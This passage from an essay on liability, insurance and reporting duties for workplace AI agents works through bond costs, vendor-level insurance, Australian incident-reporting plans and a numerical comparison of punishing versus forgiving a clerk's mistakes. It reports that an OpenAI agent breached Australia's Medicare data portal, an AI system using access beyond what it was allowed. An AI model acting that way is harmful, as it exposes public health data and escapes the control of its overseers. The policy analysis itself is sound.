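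Small firms might not be able to afford either a bond or insurance. If a firm could earn 8% on its money elsewhere, a $200,000 bond costs it $16,000 a year, while the billing clerk's delegation saves only $2,160. Insurance should be much cheaper, but the insurer has to assess the firm first. If the assessment costs $3,000 a year, it exceeds the whole saving, however careful the clerk is. A large company could spread the cost of the same assessment over hundreds of employees.

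Zhang and Xu recognize that strict certification can keep new companies out of a market. They want lighter requirements for low-risk tasks, so an agent allowed only to compare products would need less scrutiny than one allowed to pay for them. A vendor could also buy one insurance policy for all its small customers and include the cost in the subscription. The insurer would then assess the product once, and the vendor would have a reason to make it safer. However, a single policy would then carry the risk of a faulty update for all those customers.

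### Duties to report

An outsider can't claim for a loss without knowing who caused it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the government didn't learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government plans a regulator that could penalize AI companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. Officials will also consider a "failure to prevent" offense for companies that develop a harmful AI model without taking reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

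These plans are less definite than they may sound. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, but the third was only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes it. The announced penalties are aimed at AI companies, so they might not apply to a heating company that only uses an agent.

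A broader reporting duty could give insurers and researchers the accident records they lack. It would have to exclude trivial mistakes, or the regulator would receive more reports than it could handle. It could also discourage firms from looking for incidents, since they can't report what they don't know about. And the person at the gym wouldn't learn from a report to the government why they lost their place. Firms would need a separate duty to notify the people affected, at least when the firm can identify them and the harm is more than trivial.

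### When to punish and when to forgive

Harsh penalties can lead workers to hide mistakes, and the resulting losses can outweigh the benefit of the extra care. Suppose the billing clerk, under the original arrangement, notices any wrong attachment as soon as the agent sends it. If he reports it at once, the firm can warn customers and limit the loss to $20,000. Otherwise the loss reaches $200,000. If he hides the mistake, there is a 50% chance that the firm will trace it to him and dismiss him, which would cost him $10,000. A report that doesn't lead to dismissal costs him $1,000 in embarrassment and a smaller bonus.

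| Firm's policy | Hours of checking | Does he report? | Chance of an accident | Checking plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal for any accident | 0.6 | No | 0.6% | $1,236 |
| No dismissal if he reports at once | 0 | Yes | 2% | $400 |
| The same, plus a penalty for skipping 1.3 hours of checking | 1.3 | Yes | 0.15% | $108 |

The threat of dismissal makes the clerk check more, but it also makes him hide the accidents that still happen. Forgiving him makes him check less but report accidents, and in this example the faster repairs matter more than the extra accidents. The third policy does best because it punishes skipped checking and forgives reported accidents. It is also the only policy that makes delegation, which saves $180, worthwhile. If the firm always notices skipped checking, a penalty of about $60 is enough to deter it.

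American aviation has combined forgiveness and punishment since the 1970s. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a program run by NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

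Blame-free reporting suits mistakes the firm would otherwise discover late, especially when a quick repair prevents most of the harm or a setting the worker doesn't control caused the mistake. It also suits near misses, which do no damage but reveal the same weaknesses. Personal penalties suit conduct the worker chose and the firm can verify, such as connecting a banned tool, sharing a password with an AI agent or deleting a log. They also suit concealment, because forgiving it would remove the reason to report.

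Penalties can also make workers hide that they used an AI agent. If the firm punishes an agent's mistake more harshly than the same mistake made by hand, a worker may run the agent from a personal account and present the result as her own work. The firm's permissions then don't limit the agent, its logs don't record what the agent did, and the worker may not be able to report an accident without admitting she used it. The firm is safer if it treats mistakes made with an approved agent like any others and approves enough agents that people have little reason to use their own.

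An employer can forgive only its own claims. If the coordinator reports the missing households and the neighbor's floor floods anyway, the neighbor can sue, and her lawyer may be able to use the report as evidence. The company's lawyers may therefore discourage written reports even while its managers ask for them. An early report is still usually in the company's interest, because restoring 1,900 boiler visits before the freeze costs much less than defending a lawsuit after it.
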